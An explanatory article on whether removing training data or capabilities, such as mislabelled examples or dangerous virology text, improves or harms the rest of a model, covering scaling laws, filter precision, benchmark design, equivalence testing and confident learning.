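# When removing data or capabilities improves the rest of a model

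## What can be removed from a model, and why a cost is expected

An AI model gets most of its abilities from its training data, and developers often deliberately remove some of that data, such as wrong answers, near-copies, badly written web pages, insults and texts about weapons. Some developers train a model on everything first and then weaken part of what it learned. Either kind of removal can leave the rest of the model, meaning everything the developer wanted to keep, better, worse or about the same.

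Whether people expect deleting training data to help or hurt a model depends on the case. Suppose a program learns to name animals from a million photographs, 50,000 of which have the wrong label, such as a fox marked "dog". Most people would expect the program to improve if those 50,000 were deleted, even though it would have fewer photographs to learn from. Now suppose a company deletes papers on how viruses spread between hosts from the training text of a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. People usually expect this to make the model worse. It will know less about viruses, as intended, but it may also get worse at answering ordinary medical questions, and perhaps at reading scientific prose of any kind. Both cases involve deleting training data, so something other than the deletion itself must determine whether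 the model gets better or worse.

### How a model learns from data

Both programs are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Training starts from random weights. The network makes a prediction for an example, and the training software compares it with the right answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many such steps, the predictions are good. Engineers don't decide which weights hold which knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the network's internal features emerge from training. A trained model therefore has no separate file of knowledge about viruses that someone could delete, which makes removal hard.

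A language model trains on text, which software first cuts into tokens, that is, words or parts of words. The task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training software looks up the probability of the token that really came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write it as

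$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T}\log p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\right]$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens so far, $T$ is the number of predictions in a stretch of text and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many stretches. Lower is better. A right token to which the model gave a probability of one half contributes 0.69; at one tenth it contributes 2.3. The photograph program can use the same measure, with the animal's name in place of the next token.

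Developers train a language model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Because fine-tuning is cheaper, a developer who regrets removing some of its data can repeat it, whereas a bad cut in the pretraining data may affect the model for as long as it is used.

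### How a filter works

Pretraining collections hold hundreds of millions of documents or more, too many for people to read, so developers sort them with filters. Some filters are plain rules, such as a list of forbidden words. Others are classifiers, smaller models that score each document by how likely it is to be unwanted. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a classifier scores every document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

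A filter's accuracy can be measured by its precision, the share of removed items that belonged to the target, and its recall, the share of the target that it removed. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a collection of one million are about dangerous virology. At a low threshold, the filter catches 9,000 of them and also flags one percent of the 990,000 harmless documents, which is 9,900. Recall is 90 percent, but precision is only 48 percent, so more than half of the removed documents are harmless. At a higher threshold, the filter catches 6,000 and wrongly flags 990, which raises precision to 86 percent and lowers recall to 60 percent. With the same error rates, precision is lower for rarer targets, because even a small error rate produces many mistakes when most of the collection is harmless.

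### What developers remove, and when

The smallest thing to remove is a label. A team that doubts the label "dog" on a photograph can correct the label, or drop it and keep the photograph. A developer can also remove a whole example, which may be wrong, repeat other examples, or be low-quality text. A larger removal covers a whole subject, such as virology. The subject is then called the forget domain, and everything the removal should leave intact is called the retain domain. A filter can remove whole documents on the subject or single tokens within them. Finally, a developer can remove or alter some of the model's weights.

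Developers make most of these cuts before training, by editing the material out of the data. Cuts during training are rarer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes one design, in which text on a dangerous subject is allowed to change only a separate set of weights, which the developer can later delete. After training, developers can use unlearning, which changes the model's weights to remove particular knowledge or skills. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) contrasts unlearning with shaping abilities during pretraining, and notes that unlearning has the advantage of working directly on the model's own representation of the dangerous knowledge.

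The damage a removal can do depends on when it happens. If the developer filters virology papers out of the training data, the model also misses whatever else it would have learned from them. If the developer removes virology after training, the model has already learned those other things and may keep them. But by then the weights that encode virology may also be used for other subjects, so changing them can cause damage that filtering would not have.

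### Why people expect a cost

One reason is the best-known regularity in the field. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's error to its size and to the amount of data and computation that went into it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the common pattern across vision and language tasks as a power law: multiply the data by some factor, and the loss falls by a steady proportion. In an early and influential version, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the loss of a large model with limited data as

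$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $D_c$ is a constant. Doubling the data multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.095}$, or about 0.94. Read backwards, the formula predicts that deleting half the data raises the loss by about seven percent.

Cagnetta and colleagues offer an explanation for why more text keeps helping. Words far apart in a text are only weakly related, and in a small collection, coincidences obscure these relations. As the collection grows, the relations become detectable over longer distances, so the model can use more of the preceding text to predict the next token.

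A later formula separates the effect of data from the effect of size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and other trained parameters. The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can get rid of. The middle term is the penalty for limited size and the last is the penalty for limited data. For their own model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a size penalty of about 0.08, a data penalty of about 0.16 and a total near 1.94.

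The same formula predicts how much the loss would rise if training data were removed at random. Removing a tenth of Chinchilla's tokens would raise it by about 0.005, roughly a quarter of one percent, and removing half would raise it by 0.035. These figures are rough, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula extrapolates poorly to runs with much more computation than those used to fit it. Still, their order of magnitude suggests that removing one or two percent of the tokens at random should barely raise the loss.

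This follows from diminishing returns. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, point out that reducing an error rate from 3 to 2 percent might take ten times as much data. They take this to suggest that many examples are redundant, and that with a good choice of what to discard, error could even fall faster than the power law predicts. The formulas above can't represent that choice, because $D$ only counts tokens, so a page of spam counts as much as a page of a textbook. A scaling law therefore predicts the effect of removing a given amount of data, but not how the effect depends on which data is removed, which a developer who deletes virology needs to know.

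The other reason to expect a cost is experience with safety measures. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) raised the concern that alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, "may impose a 'tax' on performance". The terms "alignment tax" and "safety tax" remain in use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea back to image classifiers, where training against deliberately misleading pictures made them more robust but less accurate. By the survey's own definition, fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance".

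It is natural to believe that taking something out of a model to make it safer must also make it less useful. Bengio and colleagues list a potential trade-off between stronger safeguards and usefulness among the challenges for policymakers. They consider filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, but they also warn of filtering errors and damage to data quality.

But "inevitably" is a claim about the world, and a definition cannot settle it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) has a more neutral definition, the score on a general test before safety training minus the score after it:

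$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Phi$ for the test score. The tax can be negative, which means the score improved. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss is unavoidable. Most discussion of a safety tax concerns fine-tuning that teaches a model new behaviour, such as refusing certain requests. Deleting data before training is a different operation and need not have the same effect on the score.

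### Four ways in which a removal acts on the rest

A removal can help the retain domain by ending interference, the harm that learning one thing does to performance on another. The mislabelled foxes are a simple example. If five in a hundred fox photographs are labelled "dog", the program reaches its lowest loss on them by giving "fox" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05. The bad labels make these probabilities less accurate, but the program will still name foxes correctly if it always picks the most likely name. The harm is greater where errors cluster, for instance if most foxes photographed at night are labelled "dog". Correct text is less likely to interfere in this way. The word "culture" means different things in a virology paper and a museum guide, but a language model can usually distinguish the meanings from the surrounding words.

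Removal also frees training compute and model capacity. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a fixed compute budget lets a model of fixed size train on a fixed number of tokens. Each token the developer deletes makes room for another, and the model improves if the replacement is better. Capacity, meaning how much a network of a given size can store and compute, works similarly because weights that no longer have to encode virology can encode something else. The benefit depends on how short of capacity the model was. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, limited size adds about 0.08 to Chinchilla's loss, and a subject that fills one percent of the text can hardly account for much of that. For a model with 70 million parameters, limited size adds 0.87, about ten times as much, so the freed capacity could matter more.

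These gains have to be weighed against the loss of transfer, the help that learning one thing gives to performance on another. A virology paper also contains immunology, statistics and examples of how scientists argue from an experiment, and removing the paper removes all of these. A better filter does not solve this problem, because the paper was correctly identified as part of the forget domain but was also useful outside it. Anthropic calls it an open problem that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

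The more ordinary loss comes from removing documents by mistake. In the invented example, the classifier wrongly removes 9,900 harmless documents that have nothing to do with dangerous virology. This loss shrinks as the classifier's precision improves, unlike the loss of transfer. It is also unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects, because a classifier for dangerous virology will mostly flag vaccine research or veterinary medicine by mistake, and seldom cookery.

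The net effect depends on the sizes of these four effects, and removal always harms the rest of the model only if the two losses always outweigh the two gains. That is hard to believe for the photographs, because false labels teach almost nothing useful and losing five percent of the data makes little difference under any of the formulas above. The effect of removing the virology papers is harder to predict. They probably interfere little with other learning, and removing them frees only a modest budget, so much depends on how useful they are for learning other subjects and how many harmless documents are removed with them. Any damage should be greatest in neighbouring fields. Because those fields make up a small part of all text, the model's average loss could stay nearly the same while its knowledge of immunology got noticeably worse.

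## How to measure the effect on the rest of the model

A finding of "no harm" depends on what the developer measured and what they compared the model with. For a fair test, the developer trains at least two models of the same size and design, one on the full collection and one on the filtered collection, with the same amount of training, and gives both the same questions. The developer should choose the questions and decide how large a drop would matter before seeing any results. Removing data leaves less text to train on, which makes it harder to keep the amount of training the same.

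### Three ways to train after a cut

Take an invented example. A developer has 100 billion tokens, and a filter removes 5 percent of them. The new model, which has one billion parameters, can train on the 95 billion tokens that remain, on 100 billion with fresh text added, or on 100 billion with some of the remaining text repeated. Suppose that the developer tries all three, adds two control runs in which the deleted 5 percent is chosen at random, and gets these losses on the retain domain:

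| Training text (invented figures) | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 100 billion | 2.386 |
| Filtered | 95 billion | 2.389 |
| Random 5 percent deleted | 95 billion | 2.391 |
| Filtered, fresh text added | 100 billion | 2.380 |
| Random 5 percent deleted, same fresh text added | 100 billion | 2.382 |
| Filtered, 5 billion tokens repeated | 100 billion | 2.387 |

In the 95-billion-token run, the developer deletes the filtered text and changes nothing else. The loss on the retain domain rises by 0.003, but this model also trained on 5 percent fewer tokens. Deleting the same amount of text at random raises the loss by 0.005, about what the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts. So the filtered text helped on the retain domain, but less than average text does.

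Adding fresh text after filtering tests how best to spend a fixed compute budget when more text is available, rather than the effect of removal alone. Here the loss falls by 0.006, but a control run with the same fresh text and no filter improved by 0.004, so only 0.002 of the gain comes from the filter's choice of what to delete. With better fresh text, the total could improve even if the removal did harm. Chen and colleagues kept the number of examples equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool.

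A developer who has spare compute but no more text can repeat some of the data. The amount of training is again equal, but the model sees 5 billion tokens twice and may learn less from the second pass than it would from new text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) repeated data in *Deep Ignorance*, training their filtered models for slightly more than one pass.

### Tests near the removed subject and far from it

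A broad average can hide damage to subjects close to the target. MMLU, a common exam for language models, has 57 topics. If two of them lose ten points each and the others don't change, the average over topics falls by only 0.35 points.

A developer therefore needs separate scores for neighbouring subjects. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered out text on dangerous biology, used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to test nearby knowledge and its 53 topics outside biology to test more distant knowledge. They left virology and medical genetics out of the nearby test because these overlap heavily with the knowledge they wanted to remove, so including them would have counted the intended loss as damage. They also tested distant abilities with PIQA (everyday physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage). Chen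 and colleagues made a similar split, with chemistry and biology questions near the target and prose, code and mathematics further away.

### What MMLU and WMDP ask

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, history, philosophy and the sciences. It mostly tests school and university knowledge, so it can miss damage to a model's writing. Some of the answers in its key are also wrong. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier check that found errors in at least 5 percent of the questions in 20 topics. Half of those topics were also among the 20 least reliable for comparing models.

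WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, measures the forget domain instead. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by specialists. Because publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan.

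The biology part, WMDP-Bio, is partly guessable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When they gave three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50 and 55 percent. They then removed the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models got right, leaving a "robust" set of 868.

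Some of those 405 right answers may come from knowledge rather than tricks. Sometimes only one option is a true statement about biology, and a model that knows biology can pick it without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model got 73 percent of the 405 right and their most strictly filtered model got 49 percent, which suggests that knowledge helped. The robust set therefore probably discards some valid questions along with the guessable ones. O'Brien and colleagues' second remedy was a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, corrects for length, and picks the most probable answer.

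A filter can also remove practice at multiple-choice questions, which would lower a score without any loss of knowledge. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 such questions. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, so the gap remained. Both also gained eight to ten points on LAMBADA, which shows how much a score can depend on something other than what a filter removed.

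### Loss, accuracy and the level of chance

Loss and question-answering scores can disagree because accuracy depends only on which option the model rates most likely. Suppose a model's probability for the right option falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and no other option overtakes it. Accuracy stays the same, but the loss on that answer rises from 0.51 to 0.80. On another question, a fall from 0.26 to 0.24 may turn a right answer into a wrong one while the loss barely changes. Loss on ordinary text also averages over every token, and most of that text has nothing to do with exam knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that some filtered models predicted the structure of non-viral proteins better, although their loss on such proteins had barely changed.

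Accuracy has a further complication, which is that a model with no knowledge still scores 25 percent on four-option questions. Chen and colleagues correct for this with

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{filtered accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{unfiltered accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the filtered model does no better than guessing. If accuracy falls from 45 to 40 percent and guessing gets 25 percent (invented figures), the score is 15/20, or 0.75. The model has lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing, whereas the plain ratio of 40 to 45 would give a loss of only a ninth.

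The corrected score is unstable when the unfiltered model's accuracy is close to chance. With chance at 25 percent, a fall from 30 to 28 percent gives a score of 3/5, or 0.60. If each accuracy could be off by one point, the true score could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. The score also depends on using the right value for chance. On WMDP-Bio, someone who knows no biology would get 46 percent by choosing the longest answers. If a filter lowered a model's accuracy from 55 to 46 percent, a score calculated with chance at 25 percent would be 0.70, which would suggest that the model kept most of its knowledge even though it did no better than that person.

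### Variation between training runs

Two models trained on the same text get different scores because their random starting weights and the order of the documents differ. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text collections, with three full runs per collection at the largest size, one billion parameters. For some collections, the standard deviation between runs was as high as two points of accuracy on most tests. If the standard deviation is only one point and the removal has no effect, one filtered model and one unfiltered model will still differ by two points or more about one time in six.

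Scores also fluctuate within a run. Heineman and colleagues tested the last 30 checkpoints (saved copies) of a one-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and the scores spanned 1.7 points. They trained 20 more models, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. The benchmarks that varied most between runs were largely the ones that varied most between the last checkpoints of one run. A developer who can train only one model can get a rough idea of the noise from its checkpoints. Averaging the checkpoints' scores reduces the noise, but it can't correct for starting weights or a data order that happened to raise scores throughout the run.

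A longer exam doesn't solve the problem either. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, split the variance of a measured score into two parts,

$$\text{Var} = \sigma^2 + v$$

where $\sigma^2$ comes from differences between runs and $v$ from the limited number of test items. More items shrink $v$, but only more runs average out $\sigma^2$. Many published error bars reflect $v$ alone, so they can show that two particular models differ, but not that the difference came from the data. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) has a clear case: two runs of one configuration, with different random seeds, differed "significantly" in loss, by 0.013. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai with large variation between runs, error bars of this kind contained the true difference about 53 percent of the time instead of the intended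 95.

### Testing for equivalence

Chen and colleagues report "no significant drop" on their harmless tests. This means that the measured drop was small compared with the noise, and a noisy enough test will give that result even when the damage is serious. In an equivalence test, the developer instead states a margin $\delta$, the largest change that wouldn't matter, and presumes that the true change is at least that large until the data rule it out. The developer computes a 90 percent confidence interval for the change and declares equivalence only if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. A developer who is only worried about harm can just check that the lower end is above $-\delta$.

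Suppose the margin is one point and the measured change is a drop of half a point, with an interval from −2.1 to +1.1. The drop isn't significant, but a loss of two points remains possible, so the test doesn't establish equivalence. If more runs narrow the interval to between −0.9 and −0.1, the drop is significant and the models are also equivalent within one point. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports this combination for four models. Their scores in the two languages differed significantly, but by less than five points, which was within the margin of ten. A ten-point margin would be far too wide for judging a removal.

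The choice of margin can decide the result. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of language models had equivalent losses at a margin of 0.02, and all ten did at 0.03. Readers can judge a margin by converting it into lost data. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a margin of 0.02 would treat the random deletion of 18 percent of a 100-billion-token collection as no change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. In the invented case that would be about 0.9 points, and readers could decide whether that is small enough.

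Equivalence takes many runs to establish. Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number needed of each kind. For a test with a 5 percent error rate and an 80 percent chance of success when the two methods are truly equal, it comes to roughly

$$n \ge 17\left(\frac{\tau}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of a single run's score. They applied it to an earlier comparison of two ways to train an image model, which had used two runs of each. Such a design had about a 3 percent chance of establishing equivalence at the chosen margin, and twelve runs of each would have been needed. For a language-model test with a standard deviation of one point, a one-point margin takes about 18 runs of each kind, and a two-point margin about six. Few developers can pretrain a large model even six times. Maiwald and colleagues did establish equivalence for loss on non-viral proteins, within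 0.02, but with one run per model, so their test covers variation between proteins and not between runs.

### Small runs as predictors of large ones

Developers therefore often test a cut on small models. Magnusson and colleagues measured how well this works by training models of 14 sizes on their 25 collections. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better model at one billion parameters. With small models of 150 million parameters, it did for about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Fitting scaling laws to several sizes did no better for the same compute. A filter that removes one or two percent of the text usually changes much less than a switch to another collection, so its effect is probably harder to predict.

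The choice of measure matters a lot at this scale because small models often score near chance. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions on several benchmarks from the probability a small model assigned to the right answer than from its accuracy. Heineman and colleagues explain why with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the spread of scores among different models divided by the fluctuation between the last checkpoints of one run. For one-billion-parameter models on MMLU, switching from accuracy to a measure based on the probability of the right answer raised the ratio from 9.8 to 35.9. On a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 1.9 to 88.6.

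Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object to training small models on every collection with identical settings, as *DataDecide* and most other studies do. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the weights. They compared a web collection with a version that had less repeated text. The original gave the better small model at one learning rate, but the version with less repetition did at a slightly higher rate. Since developers tune a large model's settings to its data, comparing small models at one fixed rate can lead them to choose the wrong collection. Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which raised the correlation between small-model and large-model rankings from below 0.75 to above 0.92. The problem probably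 matters less for a one-percent cut, which should hardly change the best learning rate, than for a filter that discards half the collection.

Neither remedy deals with effects that change with size. For example, a gain from freed capacity can appear in a small run and disappear in the model the developer plans to build.

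## Removing wrongly labelled examples

Removing wrongly labelled examples seems more likely to improve the rest of a model than removing anything else. But methods that detect wrong labels also flag correct ones, and neural networks often learn well from data with many errors. Whether removal helps depends on how much harm the errors do and how many correctly labelled examples are removed with them.

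### Random and systematic errors

If a few fox photographs have random labels, training on one shifts the model's weights towards "dog" and training on another shifts them towards "cow" or "owl". These shifts mostly cancel out, while the shifts from correct labels add up. Systematic errors, such as labelling most night-time foxes "dog", don't cancel out, and training on more photographs with the same error increases the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

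Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that large networks can fit their training data perfectly by memorising individual examples, including those with wrong labels. They also prove that certain networks, given unlimited data, still reach the best possible accuracy if the errors are spread evenly over the classes. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90 percent of the labels are wrong.

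### What a noisy label is worth

With limited data, random errors do have a price. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked it out for two classes, where each label has the same probability $e$ of being wrong, independently of the others. Their learner compares candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. A rule whose true error rate is $R$ disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

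$$e + (1-2e)R$$

If $e$ is 0.20, a perfect rule disagrees with 20 percent of the labels, and a rule that is wrong about a tenth of the examples disagrees with 26 percent. The perfect rule still comes out ahead, but its lead has shrunk from ten points to six. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a lead 0.6 times as large takes $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, times as many. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the number of examples that suffices as

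$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2e)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate rules, $\varepsilon$ the true error rate that the developer will accept and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. Noise enters only through $(1-2e)^2$. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) has the same factor as the only difference between a bound for clean labels and one for noisy labels. So $n$ noisy labels are worth roughly $n(1-2e)^2$ clean ones.

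A set of 10,000 examples with an error rate of 20 percent is worth about 3,600 clean examples, and removing only the wrong ones would leave 8,000. A detector that catches every error could therefore also discard 4,400 good examples, or 55 percent of them, before removal became worse than keeping everything. Its precision would then be only 31 percent. With an error rate of 2 percent, the noisy set is worth about 9,200 clean examples and perfect removal leaves 9,800, so the detector can discard only about 6 percent of the good examples. The break-even precision is still about 26 percent, but even a perfect detector would increase the value of the data by only 6 percent.

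This rough rule comes from a bound on how many examples are enough, and it assumes two classes, independent errors at one rate below one half, and a correct rule among the candidates. Angluin and Laird show that when error rates differ between examples, the learner can prefer a wrong rule however much data it has. Suppose a tenth of the examples are of type A, with 60 percent of their labels wrong, and the rest are of type B, with 48 percent wrong. The correct rule, which classifies both types as positive, disagrees with 49.2 percent of the labels. A rule that wrongly classifies type A as negative disagrees with 47.2 percent, so the learner prefers it.

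The trouble in this example arises because wrong labels outnumber right ones for type A. Diochnos shows that an adversary who chooses which labels to flip does not necessarily increase the number of examples required, provided that the adversary can choose only from a randomly selected group of fewer than half the examples. An adversary who can also alter the examples is far more dangerous. The learner can then guarantee a true error rate below 5 percent only if fewer than 4.8 percent of the examples are corrupted.

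### Training on mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues gave the best-known evidence that networks can learn well without wrong labels being removed. They kept a set of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for every clean one, so about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10 by chance. The network still recognised 91 percent of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85 percent accuracy with ten random labels for every clean one.

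They also skewed the errors towards particular wrong classes. On MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one, this did little extra harm until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. This fits the theory that the right label must be the most common one for each type of example if the model is to learn it.

But the networks needed more clean data as the noise rose. To reach 90 percent on MNIST, a network needed 2,000 clean labels when ten random ones were added for each clean one, and 10,000 when 50 were added. Under the two-class rule, adding $\alpha$ random labels per clean one divides the value of the clean ones by $1+\alpha$. The requirement should therefore grow by a factor of 51/11, or 4.6, which is close to the measured factor of 5 even though MNIST has ten classes. Rolnick and colleagues also found that accuracy levels off once there is enough clean data,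 so removing random errors may help a developer with plenty of data only a little, but could help one with little data a lot.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find wrong labels using only the given labels and a model's predicted probabilities. The method first splits the data into, say, four parts. It trains a model on three parts and uses it to predict the labels of the fourth, then repeats this until every example has probabilities from a model that wasn't trained on it. A model trained on a wrong label might memorise it and predict the same label, which would hide the error.

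Next, the method sets a threshold for each class $j$, equal to the average probability of that class among the $n_j$ photographs labelled with it:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\ \text{labelled}\ j} p(j\mid x)$$

Suppose the model is more confident about dogs than about foxes, so the threshold is 0.9 for "dog" and 0.7 for "fox". A photograph labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.75 for "fox" then counts as a probable fox, but one labelled "fox" with a probability of 0.75 for "dog" doesn't count as a probable dog. If a photograph passes several thresholds, the method picks the most probable of those classes. If it passes none, the method leaves it out of the count.

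The counts form a table of given labels against estimated ones. The method scales up each row to match the number of photographs with that label, which makes up for those it left out. An invented result for 1,800 photographs might be:

| Given label | Probably dog | Probably fox | Probably wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 900 | 60 | 40 |
| Fox | 20 | 470 | 10 |
| Wolf | 30 | 0 | 270 |

The off-diagonal cells add up to 160 photographs, an estimated error rate of about 9 percent. The developer can remove the photographs counted in those cells. Alternatively, the developer can use each cell only to decide how many photographs to remove, starting with those where the model's probability for the estimated class exceeds its probability for the given class by the most. The developer then trains a new model on the remaining photographs, giving extra weight to classes that lost many examples.

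Northcutt and colleagues gave some CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, then used a detector to find and remove mislabelled images. With 20 percent of labels wrong, a network trained on all the images got 78.4 percent of clean test images right, and one trained after the removal got 91.1 percent. With 40 percent wrong, removal raised accuracy from 60.2 to 86.7 percent. These accuracies are averages over ten runs, which varied by much less than the gains. With 20 percent of labels wrong, 67 percent of the images the detector flagged were mislabelled, and it found 86 percent of all the mislabelled images.

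Gains on data without added errors were smaller. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing up to about a tenth of the training set raised accuracy moderately and nearly always did better than removing the same number at random. On Amazon reviews, accuracy after 20 passes through the data was 86.3 percent without cleaning and 89.8 percent with it. After 50 passes, accuracy without cleaning had fallen to 84.4 percent because the classifier was fitting the noise, while accuracy with cleaning had reached 90.2 percent. This test favours the method because Northcutt and colleagues had made the data noisier by filling about a quarter of the training set with reviews that confident learning had flagged.

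The method also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. If most photos of foxes at night are labelled "dog", the model will predict "dog" for them too, and the detector may flag the few that are labelled correctly. It can also flag correctly labelled examples simply because they are rare.

### Errors in the test set

Wrong labels in a test set can hide the benefit of removing wrongly labelled examples from the training set. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten common test sets, then had five people review each flagged item. On average, the reviewers confirmed 51 percent of the flags, and at least 3.3 percent of all labels were wrong. Among the ImageNet images that researchers use as a test set, about 6 percent of labels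 were wrong.

Correcting these errors didn't change the published ranking of models. But on the mislabelled images, larger models gave the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. If the share of such images in ImageNet rose by 6 percent, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A developer who removes systematic errors from the training data but leaves them in the test set could similarly see a better model get a worse score.

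A detector's precision can drop a lot when errors are rare. In the same review, reviewers confirmed only 54 of the 275 images flagged in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 20 percent. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors people recognise in CIFAR-10 match poorly with those that confident learning flags. By the two-class rule, when errors are this rare, removing flagged images helps only if more than about 25 percent of them are mislabelled. Removing the images flagged here would therefore do slightly more harm than good, although either effect would be under one percent.

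### Removing, correcting or down-weighting

Correcting a label keeps the example, so with a perfect detector it beats removal. With an imperfect one, it also turns some right labels into wrong ones. The two-class rule allows a comparison, because a set with $G$ right labels and $B$ wrong ones is worth $(G-B)^2/(G+B)$ clean ones. Take 10,000 labels, a fifth of them wrong, and a detector with the precision and recall that confident learning had on CIFAR-10:

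| Treatment | Right labels | Wrong labels | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Remove flagged examples | 7,150 | 280 | 6,360 |
| Flip flagged labels | 8,870 | 1,130 | 6,000 |
| Remove exactly the wrong ones | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Flip exactly the wrong ones | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

For a detector that catches every error in this set, flipping the flagged labels is better than removing the examples only if precision is above about 73 percent. Down-weighting is a compromise that keeps doubtful examples in the data but makes them count for less. If the developer flipped the flagged labels and gave them a little over a third of the normal weight, the set would be worth about 6,650, slightly more than after removal. This agrees with a conjecture by Priebe and colleagues that methods that use noisy data will outperform those that ignore it. But the developer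 has to know how reliable the flags are to choose the weight. In the CIFAR-10 tests with 20 percent noise, an older method that reweights the loss scored 78.1 percent, no better than doing nothing.

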